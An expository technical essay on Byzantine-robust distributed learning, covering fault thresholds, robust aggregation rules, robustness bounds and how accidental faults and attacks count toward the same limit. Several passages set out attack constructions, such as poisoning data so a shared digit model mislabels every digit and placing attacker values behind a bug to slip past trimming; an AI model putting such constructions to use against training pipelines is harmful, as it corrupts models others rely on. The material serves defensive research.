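# Fault thresholds in distributed learning when accidental faults count alongside attacks

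## What a fault threshold promises

In distributed learning, many participants train a single machine-learning model together. A participant may be a processor in a data centre, a phone or a whole hospital. Each computes on its own share of the data, and a central server combines the results. Some of those results will be wrong, because a chip miscalculates or a programmer confuses grams with kilograms, and some may come from an attacker who wants to ruin the model. Many training methods therefore guarantee that training will still reach a good model, in a mathematically precise sense, even if up to f of the n participants misbehave in any way. The number f is the fault threshold, and an operator must choose it before training begins.

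### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which form a vector θ. A loss function measures how badly the model performs on given data, and its gradient points in the direction of steepest increase. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly stepping against the gradient. In each round, the server sends θ to all n participants. Participant i computes the gradient gᵢ on its own data and sends it back. The server combines the n gradients into one vector R and updates the parameters to θ − γR, where the learning rate γ scales the step.

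In ordinary training R is the plain average, and a single participant can move a plain average anywhere. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in one line. For any target vector U, let participant n send

gₙ = nU − (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ₋₁).

The other gradients cancel, so the sum is nU and the average is U. The same trick works against any weighted sum whose weights are all non-zero, so giving some participants less weight than others does not prevent it.

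To hit a chosen U, the sender must know what everybody else is sending. A participant with an accidental fault can do great harm without that knowledge. Suppose five participants should all report a value near 1 in one coordinate of the gradient. Four send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, but the fifth has a units error and sends 1,000. The average is 200.8, so the server takes a step about 200 times too long in that coordinate.

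### The Byzantine model

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave such participants their name. The paper deals with computer systems in which malfunctioning components send conflicting information to different parts of the system. It restates the problem as one about generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". In a later note on the paper, Lamport explained that an older puzzle about dining philosophers had taught him how much attention a story attracts. The treachery comes from the story used to present the engineering problem of component failure.

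A Byzantine participant is one whose updates may be anything. The definition leaves out intention because the server receives only a vector of numbers, with no reason attached. Leaving it out also makes the theorems stronger, since a proof that holds for every possible vector covers whatever a broken chip produces, without requiring a statistical model of broken chips. Writers on machine learning have kept the definition this broad. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels alongside coordinated attacks, and *Fault Tolerant ML* (Dahan and Levy, 2024) refers to incorrect updates "due to malice or error".

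Because the threshold covers any kind of fault, it counts mild faults the same as severe ones. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine participants know the server's rule and every other participant's gradient, and that they can coordinate. Few accidents are as damaging as an attack under those conditions, but a machine with a bad memory chip still counts as one of the f faults, just as a well-informed attacker does.

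A participant is honest if its updates meet a theorem's conditions for correct participants, which is a stricter test than good intentions. Blanchard and colleagues require honest gradients to be independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient. They therefore list bias in how data samples are spread across the machines as a possible cause of Byzantine failure, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

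### Why more than half must be honest

Suppose there are n = 20 participants, of which f = 10 may be faulty. Ten send the vector a, and the other ten send the vector b. The right answer could be a or b, depending on which ten are honest. The server receives the same twenty vectors in both cases, so any rule gives the same output in both. In at least one case, that output is wrong by at least half the distance between a and b. Since a and b can be any distance apart, no bound on the error can hold.

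The argument requires two groups of n − f participants with no member in common, and such groups exist exactly when f is at least n/2. Every robust rule therefore requires n > 2f, as Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) state in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. With 20 participants, f can be at most 9. The argument also assumes that the server has no information except the vectors. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that some methods fall outside this theory because they score each update against a clean dataset held at the server. In practice, a server often has no such dataset.

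In distributed learning with a trusted server, a bare majority of honest participants can suffice. The limit is stricter in the older problem studied by Lamport and colleagues, who showed that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal if they communicate by ordinary messages. Their generals have no headquarters, so a traitor can tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat, and the loyal generals must still all do the same thing. A trusted server removes this difficulty because each participant sends one vector to it and every participant receives the same model.

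### Rules that replace the average

A robust aggregation rule replaces averaging with a method whose output stays near the average of the honest inputs when some inputs are arbitrary. The five numbers 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1,000 show how the common rules work.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the participants' values in each coordinate, and here it returns 1.0. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the f largest and the f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining n − 2f. With f = 1, it drops 1,000 and also 0.9, which is a good value, and returns 1.03.

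The geometric median works on whole vectors and is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the inputs. The plain average minimises the sum of *squared* distances, so a remote input influences it far more.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which scores each input by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the input with the lowest score. Krum counts only near neighbours because, if it counted all distances, f − 1 colluders could send remote vectors that shift the centre of the whole set, and one more could place its vector at the new centre and be selected. The original proof needs 2f + 2 < n, which allows at most f = 8 for 20 participants. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) analyses a slight variant that uses n − f neighbours, including the input itself, and its proof also covers f = 9. Multi-Krum averages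 the m inputs with the lowest scores.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, also from Allouah and colleagues, prepares the inputs for one of the other rules. It replaces each input with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting the input itself. In the example, the four good values all become 1.0, while 1,000 becomes about 251. Because the good inputs now agree, the results are easier to aggregate with the next rule.

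The rules also differ in how much computation they need. In Dahan and Levy's comparison, the trimmed mean needs little more than plain averaging, while the computation for Krum and for nearest-neighbour mixing grows with the square of the number of participants. They propose an alternative to mixing that needs less computation. It runs any robust rule, then averages the n − f inputs closest to that rule's output.

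Trimming, Krum and mixing all need a value for f, the number of Byzantine participants. The operator chooses an estimate, f̂, without knowing the true number. The formulas below assume f̂ = f, but setting f̂ too high or too low causes its own problems.

### How far the output can stray

Allouah and colleagues also introduced the measure by which most recent papers compare these rules. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust, for f < n/2, if for any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and for every subset S of n − f of them

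‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the mean of the vectors in S. In words: pick any n − f of the inputs and take their mean. The squared distance from the rule's output to that mean is at most κ times the average squared distance of the chosen inputs from the same mean. The number κ is the robustness coefficient, and a smaller one is better.

The inequality has to hold for every subset of n − f participants because the server cannot identify the honest ones. If the first four values in the example are honest, their mean is 1.0 and the median has no error. But if the participant with 1,000 is honest and has very unusual data, and the one with 0.9 is Byzantine, the honest mean is about 251 and the median is off by about 250. The definition allows this error because the honest values are also widely scattered, so a κ of about one third is enough to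 satisfy the inequality.

One third is also the smallest κ that any rule can achieve with five participants and one fault, because κ cannot be smaller than f/(n − 2f). To see this, suppose n − f participants send 0 and f send 1. If the honest group is the n − f participants that sent 0, its spread is zero, so a robust rule must return 0. But the honest group could also be the f participants that sent 1 and n − 2f of those that sent 0. The rule still returns 0, while the group's mean is f/(n − f), so the squared error is f²/(n − f)². The group's average squared spread is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Therefore κ must be at least the squared error divided by the average squared spread, which is f/(n − 2f).

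Researchers have proved guarantees for particular rules in the form of upper bounds on κ. Allouah and colleagues prove that κ for the trimmed mean is at most 6r(1 + r), where r = f/(n − 2f). Practitioners preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but it had no such guarantee until Bareilles and colleagues provided one in February 2026. They define an optimal coefficient κ*, the smallest κ for which a given rule satisfies the inequality, and bound it from above and below. They also slightly tighten the known bound for Krum and show that some earlier analyses thought to be tight were loose. The table applies these formulas to 20 participants, with Multi-Krum averaging n − f inputs.

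| f | Lowest κ possible for any rule | Proved κ, trimmed mean | Proved κ, Krum | Proved κ, Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.35 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 36 | 17 | 17 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 149 | 32 | 32 |

A threshold of f = 9 is allowed, but its guarantee is much weaker than the one at f = 5. Raising f from 5 to 9 less than doubles the number of tolerated faults, while the best possible κ rises ninefold and the proved κ of the trimmed mean rises by a factor of 33. Setting f near n/2 "to be safe" therefore gives a guarantee that covers more faults but ensures very little about the result.

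These bounds are a good guide to how the error grows with f but a poor guide to which rule to choose. Allouah and colleagues prove that nearest-neighbour mixing changes a coefficient κ into at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). For 17 participants and f = 4, this raises their bound for Krum from 8.7 to 23.8, which is a weaker guarantee. Yet mixing improved the worst results in their experiments, where they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 4 Byzantine participants out of 17 and very uneven data, under five different attacks. Krum's worst accuracy across the attacks was 10% without mixing, no better than guessing among ten digits, and 70% with it. The trimmed mean's worst accuracy rose from 27% to 79%. Training without faults reached 98%. All five attacks were deliberate, so the results are little evidence of how the rules would handle ordinary breakdowns.

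### What training then reaches

We need to use the bound on one round's error to draw a conclusion about the finished model. Suppose first that every honest participant computes its gradient on all of its data. The honest gradients will still differ because the data differ from one participant to another. This is called heterogeneity, and papers usually assume that at every θ the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean is at most G². An (f, κ)-robust rule then gives the server a vector R whose squared distance from the honest mean is at most κG².

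*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) shows that from this point on, one can ignore the Byzantine participants and treat the problem as ordinary gradient descent with slightly wrong gradients. While the true gradient is large compared with the error, a step against R still lowers the loss. Once the true gradient is about as small as the error, R may point in almost any direction, so further progress is no longer certain.

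The theorem of Allouah and colleagues has just this shape. Write J for the average loss of the honest participants, J* for its lowest value, θ₀ for the starting model and L for a constant that limits how fast J's gradient can change. After T rounds with learning rate 1/L, the model θ̂ that the method returns satisfies

‖∇J(θ̂)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(J(θ₀) − J*)/T.

More rounds shrink the second term towards zero but don't change the first. For 20 participants, f = 3 and the trimmed mean, the first term is 6.2G², so the theorem allows a final gradient up to 2.5 times as long as G. Part of the first term is unavoidable, since no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of (f/n)G² on every problem of this kind. If the honest participants all have the same loss function, G is zero and the first term disappears. A company that shuffles its data evenly over its own machines comes close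 to that case, unlike a group of hospitals with different patients.

The theorem guarantees less than a good model. A small gradient means that the loss is nearly level at θ̂, but it doesn't imply any particular accuracy. This is the usual target for neural networks because finding the lowest point is generally infeasible. J also averages over only the honest participants, so if one hospital's server is faulty and counts as Byzantine, J excludes its patients. The theorem also assumes that the same group stays honest throughout training, which accidental faults can easily violate. With f + 1 faults, the theorem gives no guarantee, though the model may still turn out well.

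In practice, participants save time by computing each gradient on a small random batch of data. This adds gradient noise, a random error with variance at most σ², which scatters the honest updates just as heterogeneity does. Ruan and colleagues show that this noise raises the floor to the order of κ(σ² + G²). To counter it, they use local momentum, in which each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients so that much of the noise cancels. The noise then contributes only a term that shrinks as 1/√T, and the floor returns to the order of κG². Ruan and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so a sharper analysis of the same methods would not remove either floor.

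A fixed G is often too strong an assumption. Even in least-squares regression, the honest gradients can move further and further apart as θ moves away from the solution. Recent theorems therefore allow a spread of G² + B²‖∇J(θ)‖², where B measures how the disagreement grows with the gradient, but this lowers the threshold. Gaucher and colleagues restate an earlier result that no algorithm has a useful guarantee once f/n exceeds 1/(2 + B²), a fraction known as the breakdown point. It is one half when B = 0 and one third when B = 1, so the largest f for 20 participants falls from 9 to 6. Their own convergence theorem requires κB² < 1, which gives the same limit, f/n < 1/(2 + B²), for a rule with the best possible κ. If participants' data differ in this way, an operator who takes "fewer than half" from the simplest theorem may choose a threshold that no theorem supports.

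## Decide which faults count toward the threshold

The theorems cover both accidents and attacks, so both count toward the same limit f. An operator who expects up to three accidentally faulty participants and up to two attackers at the same time needs f̂ to be at least 5. A participant that is both broken and hacked counts once, because f counts participants rather than faults.

### How a bug can shelter an attacker

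Suppose seven participants report one coordinate of the gradient. Five are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so the honest mean is 1.0. An attacker sends 4, and a participant with a bug sends 100. The plain average of all seven values is 15.57.

An operator who worried only about the attacker would set f̂ = 1. The trimmed mean would then drop one value from each end, 0.9 and 100, and return 1.62. The 100 came from the bug, so the attacker's 4 would stay in the average. With f̂ = 2, the trimmed mean drops both bad values and the two lowest honest ones, and returns 1.03.

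An attacker who knew about the bug could do much more damage. With f̂ = 1, the trimmed mean would remove the 100 but keep an attacker's value of 99, which would push the output to 20.62. If the operator repaired the seventh participant so that it sent 1.0, the output would stay between 0.9 and 1.1 whatever the attacker sent.

If the bug had produced −100, trimming one value from each end would have removed both bad values and returned exactly 1.0. A guarantee can't depend on the bad values falling at opposite ends, so it requires f̂ = 2 here. But a larger setting raises the lowest possible κ, which for seven participants is 0.2 at f = 1, 0.67 at f = 2 and 3 at f = 3. An operator therefore has good reason not to count a fault that the theorem can handle in another way.

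### The test for a single fault

For each fault, the operator should ask whether the participant's updates still meet the conditions for honest participants. Ruan and colleagues state these conditions formally:

- On average over the random choice of batch, the update equals the gradient of the participant's own loss.
- The variance of the update around that gradient is at most σ².
- The honest participants' gradients differ from their mean by an average squared distance of at most G² + B²‖∇J‖².

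They also require the random errors of different participants to be independent.

A faulty participant counts toward f if its updates break the conditions, even if the fault is accidental. If the updates still meet the conditions, the participant does not count toward f, but the operator may have to assume a larger σ, G or B, which raises the error floor. Ruan and colleagues show that a non-zero B multiplies the floor given earlier for training without momentum, κ(σ² + G²), by 1/(1 − κB²).

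| Fault | Does the participant stay honest? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra noise, for example from a smaller batch | Yes, if the average stays correct and the variance has a known bound | A larger σ |
| Unusual but correct data | Yes, if the difference from the others has a known bound | A larger G or B |
| A few wrong labels in every participant's data | Usually | A small extra error |
| Mostly wrong labels at one participant | No | One from f |
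| A sign or units bug in the update | No | One from f |
| Corrupted arithmetic | Only if the error is small and averages out | Otherwise one from f |

The table leaves out stale updates because they are correct for an older model and need separate treatment. It also leaves out faults that the server detects and discards, because they count less toward the threshold.

Whether corrupted arithmetic passes the test depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit format for decimal numbers, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An operator who can't rule out the second kind of error has no usable bound on the variance and should count the machine toward the threshold.

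Wrong labels are harder to classify because the participant may compute the exact gradient of its own loss, even though that loss rewards wrong answers. Formally, an operator could call this participant honest and accept its loss as part of the goal. That makes little sense if the labels are mistakes, so the first condition should refer to the loss the participant would have had with correct labels.

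The way in which the mistakes are spread also matters. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, consider a system in which f of the n participants have entirely corrupt datasets and every participant may also have b corrupt examples out of m. They prove that a suitable robust method reaches a loss within the order of

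(f/n) · G²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ

of the lowest possible value, and that no method can guarantee a better order. Here σ² measures how much the gradient varies between examples within one participant's data, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum.

Suppose 20 hospitals train a model together on datasets of equal size. If occasional slips make 5% of the labels wrong at every hospital, the mistakes contribute an error of order 0.05σ²/μ and no hospital counts toward f. If one hospital has all its labels wrong, perhaps because of a careless labelling contractor, the number of wrong labels is the same, but the error is of order 0.05G²/μ and that hospital counts as one of the f faulty participants. The concentrated mistakes do more harm when hospitals differ from one another more than examples do within one dataset.

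### When it is cheaper to keep an odd participant

When a participant has unusual but correct data, an operator can compare the effects of counting it as faulty or as honest. Suppose 20 participants use the trimmed mean and the operator already allows for three other faults. Counting this participant as a fourth fault raises the proved κ from 1.6 to 2.7, while counting it as honest leaves κ at 1.6 but increases the spread of the honest gradients.

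Let G₀² be the average squared spread of the other 16 honest participants, and let D be the distance from their mean to the odd participant's gradient. The spread of all 17 is then

(16/17)G₀² + (16/289)D².

The error floor is proportional to κ times the spread when B = 0 and the gradients contain no noise. Keeping the participant therefore gives the lower floor as long as D is less than about 3.7 times G₀, and it also keeps the participant's data in the goal. The 3.7 depends on a proved bound that may be loose, but the comparison shows that a participant can be quite unusual before it makes sense to count it toward f.

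### How heterogeneity lowers the limit itself

Unusual data can also reduce the number of faults that any method can tolerate. The limit given earlier, f/n < 1/(2 + B²), comes from *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023). The paper first explains why B is needed, using a least-squares problem with one parameter θ and two honest participants. One holds a data point with input 1 and target 0, so its gradient is θ. The other holds a point with input 0 and target 1, so its prediction doesn't depend on θ and its gradient is always 0.

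The mean of the two gradients is θ/2, and their average squared distance from it is θ²/4. This distance grows without limit as θ grows, so no fixed G can bound it on its own. But it equals the square of the mean gradient, so the condition holds exactly with G = 0 and B = 1.

The second participant's data carry no information about θ, and participants like this lower the breakdown point. Suppose there are nine participants, three of them Byzantine. Three report gradients of a loss that is lowest at 0, three report gradients of the same loss shifted so that it is lowest at a distant point z, and the remaining three always report a zero gradient. The right answer is z if the first three are Byzantine and 0 if the second three are. As in the earlier argument for an honest majority, the server can't tell the two cases apart and z can be arbitrarily far away, so no bound on the error can hold.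 Only a third of the participants are Byzantine, but there are as many of them as there are honest participants whose data carry information about θ.

In general, the argument needs f informative honest participants and n − 2f uninformative ones. Their gradients satisfy the heterogeneity condition with G = 0 and B² = (n − 2f)/f, which rearranges to the breakdown point, f/n = 1/(2 + B²). The full proof by Allouah and colleagues replaces the flat losses with nearly flat ones and makes them flatter as z moves away.

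Below the breakdown point, heterogeneity still makes each fault more expensive. Allouah and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient smaller than

(1/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

With 20 participants and f = 6, the middle fraction rises from 0.75 when B = 0 to 3 when B = 1. With f = 3, it rises only from 0.21 to 0.27.

A particular aggregation rule may have a lower limit than the best possible rule. The convergence theorem requires κB² < 1, and the κ proved for the trimmed mean with 20 participants is 0.84 at f = 2 and 1.6 at f = 3. If B = 1, an operator who relies on these values can set the threshold no higher than 2, although the breakdown point would allow 6.

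The same formula shows why an operator should not treat a units bug as heterogeneity. Suppose 18 of 20 participants send the gradient g, another sends 1,000g because of a bug, and the operator counts all 19 as honest. Their spread then requires a B² of about 17, so the system can tolerate only one Byzantine participant. If the operator had counted the bug as a fault, the system could have tolerated nine faults, including the bug.

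A sign bug, by contrast, hardly affects B. If 18 participants send g and one sends −g, B² is about 0.25. The bug fails the test because the update it produces is wrong on average, so accepting that update as honest would mean trying to increase that participant's loss.

Experiments suggest that the lower limit matters in practice. Allouah and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to recognise handwritten digits, with 10 honest participants and between one and nine Byzantine ones. Each participant had images of a single digit, and the Byzantine participants used a sign-flipping attack, which resembles a fault a programmer could introduce by accident. They combined nearest-neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. All four combinations failed to converge once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine. This fits a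 breakdown point well below one half, but the four methods are related, and their results don't prove that every method would fail.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, shorten the longest gradients before applying a robust rule. With 20 participants and f = 3, their method cuts the five longest gradients to the length of the sixth longest. They prove that the error can fall below the earlier lower bound if there is a known limit on the length of the honest gradients at the starting model. Clipping would reduce a gradient that is 1,000 times too long to an ordinary length, but it would not correct a wrong direction. The method also still needs a value for f.

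### How honest minorities drop out

An honest participant with unusual data does not count toward f, but the rule may still ignore it. A robust rule must return any vector that n − f̂ participants all send, as the lower bound on κ showed. Suppose f̂ = 3 and there are 20 hospitals, all honest. Seventeen send 0 in some coordinate, while three that treat a rare disease send 1. The honest mean is 0.15, but every robust rule must return 0. The server cannot distinguish the three hospitals from three faulty machines, and a larger f̂ would let it ignore a larger minority.

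Attackers can make the problem worse. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). For single numbers, SMEA finds the n − f values with the smallest variance and averages them. Suppose that five of 15 participants are Byzantine, and that five honest participants send 1 and the other five send −1. The honest values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the Byzantine participants all send 2, their values and the five honest 1s form a group of ten with a variance of only 0.25. SMEA selects this group, discards half of the honest values, and returns 1.5, which is larger than any honest value. The construction works in this form when f is at least n/3.

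Less extreme versions of this problem are likely wherever participants collect their own data. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) give the examples of hospitals that specialise in certain diseases and phone users of different ages who photograph different things. They reweight each participant's examples so that every local dataset behaves as if it had the same mix of labels, which brings honest gradients closer together before the server compares them. The method needs a shared target mix, fixed before training. It addresses only differences in the mix of labels, and it can't create examples of a disease that a hospital has never seen.

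In some applications, such as content moderation, no measurement can distinguish participants who are wrong from those who are only unusual. A participant can always claim that its labels reflect a sincere view of what counts as abusive. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that rejecting such a participant as an outlier may mean rejecting a minority's viewpoint.

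A participant counted toward f is excluded from J, the loss that the guarantee concerns. Few operators will mind losing an attacker's data, but after an accident the data may be perfectly good and only the machine broken. Suppose each of ten participants holds all the examples of one digit, and the one with the sevens develops a sign bug. Even if the server ignored that participant perfectly, the model would have no correct examples of a seven to learn from, so it could satisfy the theorem and still never recognise one. Repairing the participant would restore those examples, whereas raising f̂ would only make the theorem allow for their absence.

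### Are accidents milder than the theorems assume?

One could object that this way of counting is too strict. If accidents do less harm than the well-informed attackers the theorems assume, perhaps they should count less toward the threshold.

Research on data poisoning is the closest test of this objection. In data poisoning, the participant runs the correct program on bad data, so its update is always the gradient of some loss. The same is true of accidental labelling errors, although a poisoner chooses the errors to do as much harm as possible.

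The 2022 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues argues that restricting the attacker to bad data may not help. It proves that if a participant can steer a shared model to a chosen target by sending false gradients, it can also get the model as close as it likes to that target by supplying false data. The theorem concerns personalised learning, in which each participant trains its own model and a penalty ties that model to a shared one. It has several further conditions:

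- Every participant's loss is convex, so it has no local minima that are worse than the lowest point.
- The learning rate is constant.
- The false gradients settle down to a fixed vector.
- Any honest participant that supplies enough data will obtain a personal model close to the one it wants, whatever the others do.

Under these conditions, the attacker can find the personal model that would produce the false gradient, then label enough examples with it to make the system learn that model.

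An attack can succeed with little bad data. For linear regression with a squared penalty, a single data point is enough, though the size of its input must grow in proportion to the number of participants N and its label in proportion to N². In an experiment with ten honest participants and 60,000 correctly labelled images of digits, 2,000 poisoned examples were enough for an effective attack. The target model labelled every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. In a related experiment with false gradients, the attack failed when the researchers replaced the squared penalty with an unsquared one.

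This result gives only limited support for treating every accident as a worst case. The attacker chooses its data to reach a particular target, which careless labelling would not do. Deep neural networks also generally lack the required learning property, although the theory can apply when only the last layer is trained. Boudou and colleagues add that the proof covers ordinary distributed training and does not extend to robust aggregation rules.

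For robust rules, the 2024 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues shows that no method of the kind it studies can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)G²/μ, even if the f faulty participants can only poison their data. The trimmed mean with local momentum achieves an error of this order even when faulty participants send arbitrary updates. A rule that tolerates arbitrary updates can therefore have an error guarantee within a constant factor of the best possible against bad data alone. The result assumes that honest participants draw fresh examples throughout training and that the loss belongs to a class for which a small gradient implies a loss close to its minimum.

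That comparison concerns how well training fits the participants' data. Boudou and colleagues find a difference when they study performance on new data. They measure uniform stability, the most that replacing one training example at an honest participant can change the model's loss on any example. A stable method can't depend heavily on individual examples, so its performance on new data stays close to its performance in training.

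For SMEA and convex losses, the researchers show that poisoned data worsen the stability bound by a term of order f/(n − f). With arbitrary updates, the term is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)) when f is n/3 or more. For 15 participants, these expressions equal 0.5 and 1 at f = 5, and 0.88 and 2.6 at f = 7. In a simulation with 15 participants and one example at each, arbitrary updates produced a larger gap between performance on training data and on new data than the worst poisoning did, for every f from 1 to 7. However, the researchers designed the data to bring out the difference, and they have no matching lower bound for f below n/3, the range most operators would want to stay in.

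The reason the bounds differ helps to classify accidental faults. In the proof for arbitrary updates, Byzantine participants watch the messages and change their behaviour when a single honest example changes. A poisoned participant must commit to its dataset in advance, and its gradients obey the same limits on length and rate of change as other participants' gradients. Bad labels obey those limits too. A flipped exponent bit or a transmission error may exceed them, so the milder bound doesn't cover such faults, even when they are accidental.

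Even the milder bound is too large for an operator to ignore three mislabelled datasets. With 20 participants, three of them poisoned, and 1,000 examples at each, the poisoning term is 3/17, or about 0.18. The corresponding term for ordinary sensitivity to a single example is 1/17,000.

The strongest evidence for the objection comes from Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They show that plain averaging can do better than robust rules when the only fault is wrong labels and the honest participants' data differ greatly from one another. Let δ be the fraction of participants that are poisoned, ξ the largest distance of any honest participant's gradient from the mean of the honest gradients, and A the largest distance of any poisoned participant's gradient from that same mean. The error floor is of order δ²A²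 for plain averaging and ρ²ξ² for a robust rule, where ρ measures the rule's quality and can't be smaller than δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is at most one third.

Plain averaging has a smaller bound than the robust rule whenever δA is less than ρξ. With one participant in ten poisoned, its bound is smaller than even the best possible robust rule's if A is less than 1.25ξ. Peng and colleagues prove that wrong labels can move the gradient only a limited distance in softmax regression, a standard method for sorting examples into classes, provided that all input values are non-negative. When each honest participant holds a different single class and their inputs have similar sizes, A is of the same order as ξ. The robust rule then gains little by excluding the poisoned participant, and it loses useful information from honest ones.

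The experiments used ten participants, one of which had wrong labels. Depending on the test, it either relabelled each digit b as 9 − b or chose the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. When each participant held data from only one class, plain averaging gave the best accuracy in softmax regression and in neural networks trained on digits and on small colour photographs. The trimmed mean failed in the neural-network tests. When the data were evenly mixed, plain averaging was noticeably less accurate than the robust rules in softmax regression. With moderately uneven data, the best methods for softmax regression were the robust rule FABA and LFighter, which looks for clusters of poisoned gradients.

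These results justify an exception for faults with a known, modest bound. They don't justify counting each accident as half a fault, because the theorems don't allow fractional faults. An operator has a good case for plain averaging if they can show that bad labels are the only danger and that these shift gradients no further than the ordinary differences between honest workers do. That case fails if even one attacker or units bug is possible, because A must cover the worst fault in the system and either one can make A very large.

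## Check whether the faulty participants may change from round to round

An operator also has to choose the period over which to count faults. "At most f Byzantine participants" can mean at most f in any one round, or at most f different participants over the whole run. The two counts are the same if an attacker controls the same three machines throughout. They can differ widely for accidents, which may affect different participants in different rounds.

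Suppose each of 20 participants has a 2% chance of a fault in each round, independently across participants and rounds. On average, only 0.4 participants are faulty in a round. But the probability that a participant has no faults in 200 rounds is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so on average 19.6 participants have had at least one fault by then. This average passes 10, half of all participants, in round 35. A theorem that requires the same majority to stay honest throughout is therefore of little use here, even though 98% of the updates are correct.

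### When a limit for each round is enough

The inequality that defines a robust aggregation rule applies to a single round and holds for every possible group of n − f honest participants. If all honest participants had the same gradient, a robust rule would return it in every round, no matter which participants were faulty. Changing which participants are faulty causes problems only when honest gradients differ or when the method carries information from one round to the next.

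Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, prove a guarantee for a case close to this ideal. Each participant holds an equal share of N examples from one distribution and computes its gradient on the whole share in every round. The server divides the participants into groups, averages the gradients within each group and takes the geometric median of the averages. If three of 20 participants are faulty and the server forms ten groups of two, at least seven averages contain no faulty update.

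The set of faulty participants may change every round, provided that 2(1 + ε)f ≤ n for some fixed ε > 0. The proof shows that the geometric median is close to the true gradient at every possible θ at once. The next step therefore points in roughly the right direction, however far earlier faults have pushed the model.

After a number of rounds that grows only as log N, the distance from the best parameters is of order √(df/N) for a model with d parameters. That is at most √f times the smallest distance possible without faults, and only more data can reduce it. The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, and the losses of deep neural networks generally aren't.

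Chen and colleagues also treat temporary faults differently from lasting ones. A participant may send anything, or nothing, in one round and be honest again in the next. But if a participant's stored data become corrupt, every later gradient it sends is wrong. The guarantee covers such corruption at no more than f different participants over the whole run.

### Why noisy gradients call for a memory

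When participants use small batches, gradient noise makes small errors hard to recognise. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, explain that Byzantine participants can add a bias of order σ√(f/n) in every round without being detected. If the bias always points the same way, it accumulates. Larger batches would shrink it, but the theory requires batches of order T examples in each of T rounds. For 1,000 rounds, that is about a million gradient computations per participant.

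Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that a method without memory cannot remove this error. Their proof compares two training problems, which are easy to follow with numbers:

- In one problem, everybody is honest. The gradient is usually θ, but 1% of batches contain a rare example and give θ − 10. The average gradient is θ − 0.1, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0.1.
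- In the other problem, every correct gradient is θ, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0. In each round, some Byzantine participants send θ − 10, just as often as the rare batches would have produced it.

A server that ignores who sent which number receives the same numbers in both problems, so it must fail on at least one. In general, the loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order (f/n)σ²/μ, however long training lasts. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median all have this weakness if the server applies them to each round's gradients separately.

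The server can tell the two problems apart if it tracks the senders and the Byzantine participants stay the same. Every participant eventually draws rare batches, while the false values keep coming from the same few participants. But if different participants may be Byzantine in each round, they can copy the random pattern of the rare batches. The lower bound then applies to every method, with or without memory, as long as each participant computes one noisy gradient per round.

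This result has two limits for someone planning for accidents. The faults in the proof imitate plausible data, which a crash or a units bug seldom does. The theorem also applies only when there are at least 4(1 + ln T) Byzantine participants, where T is the number of rounds. For 200 rounds that means 26, so the theorem does not formally cover a system of 20 participants.

### How momentum reduces the noise

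The remedy proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues is the local momentum introduced earlier. In round t, participant i sends the average

mᵢ,ₜ = (1 − β)gᵢ,ₜ + βmᵢ,ₜ₋₁,

where β is between 0 and 1. A gradient from s rounds ago has the weight (1 − β)βˢ, so the average mainly reflects the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. That is 10 rounds for β = 0.9 and 100 rounds for β = 0.99.

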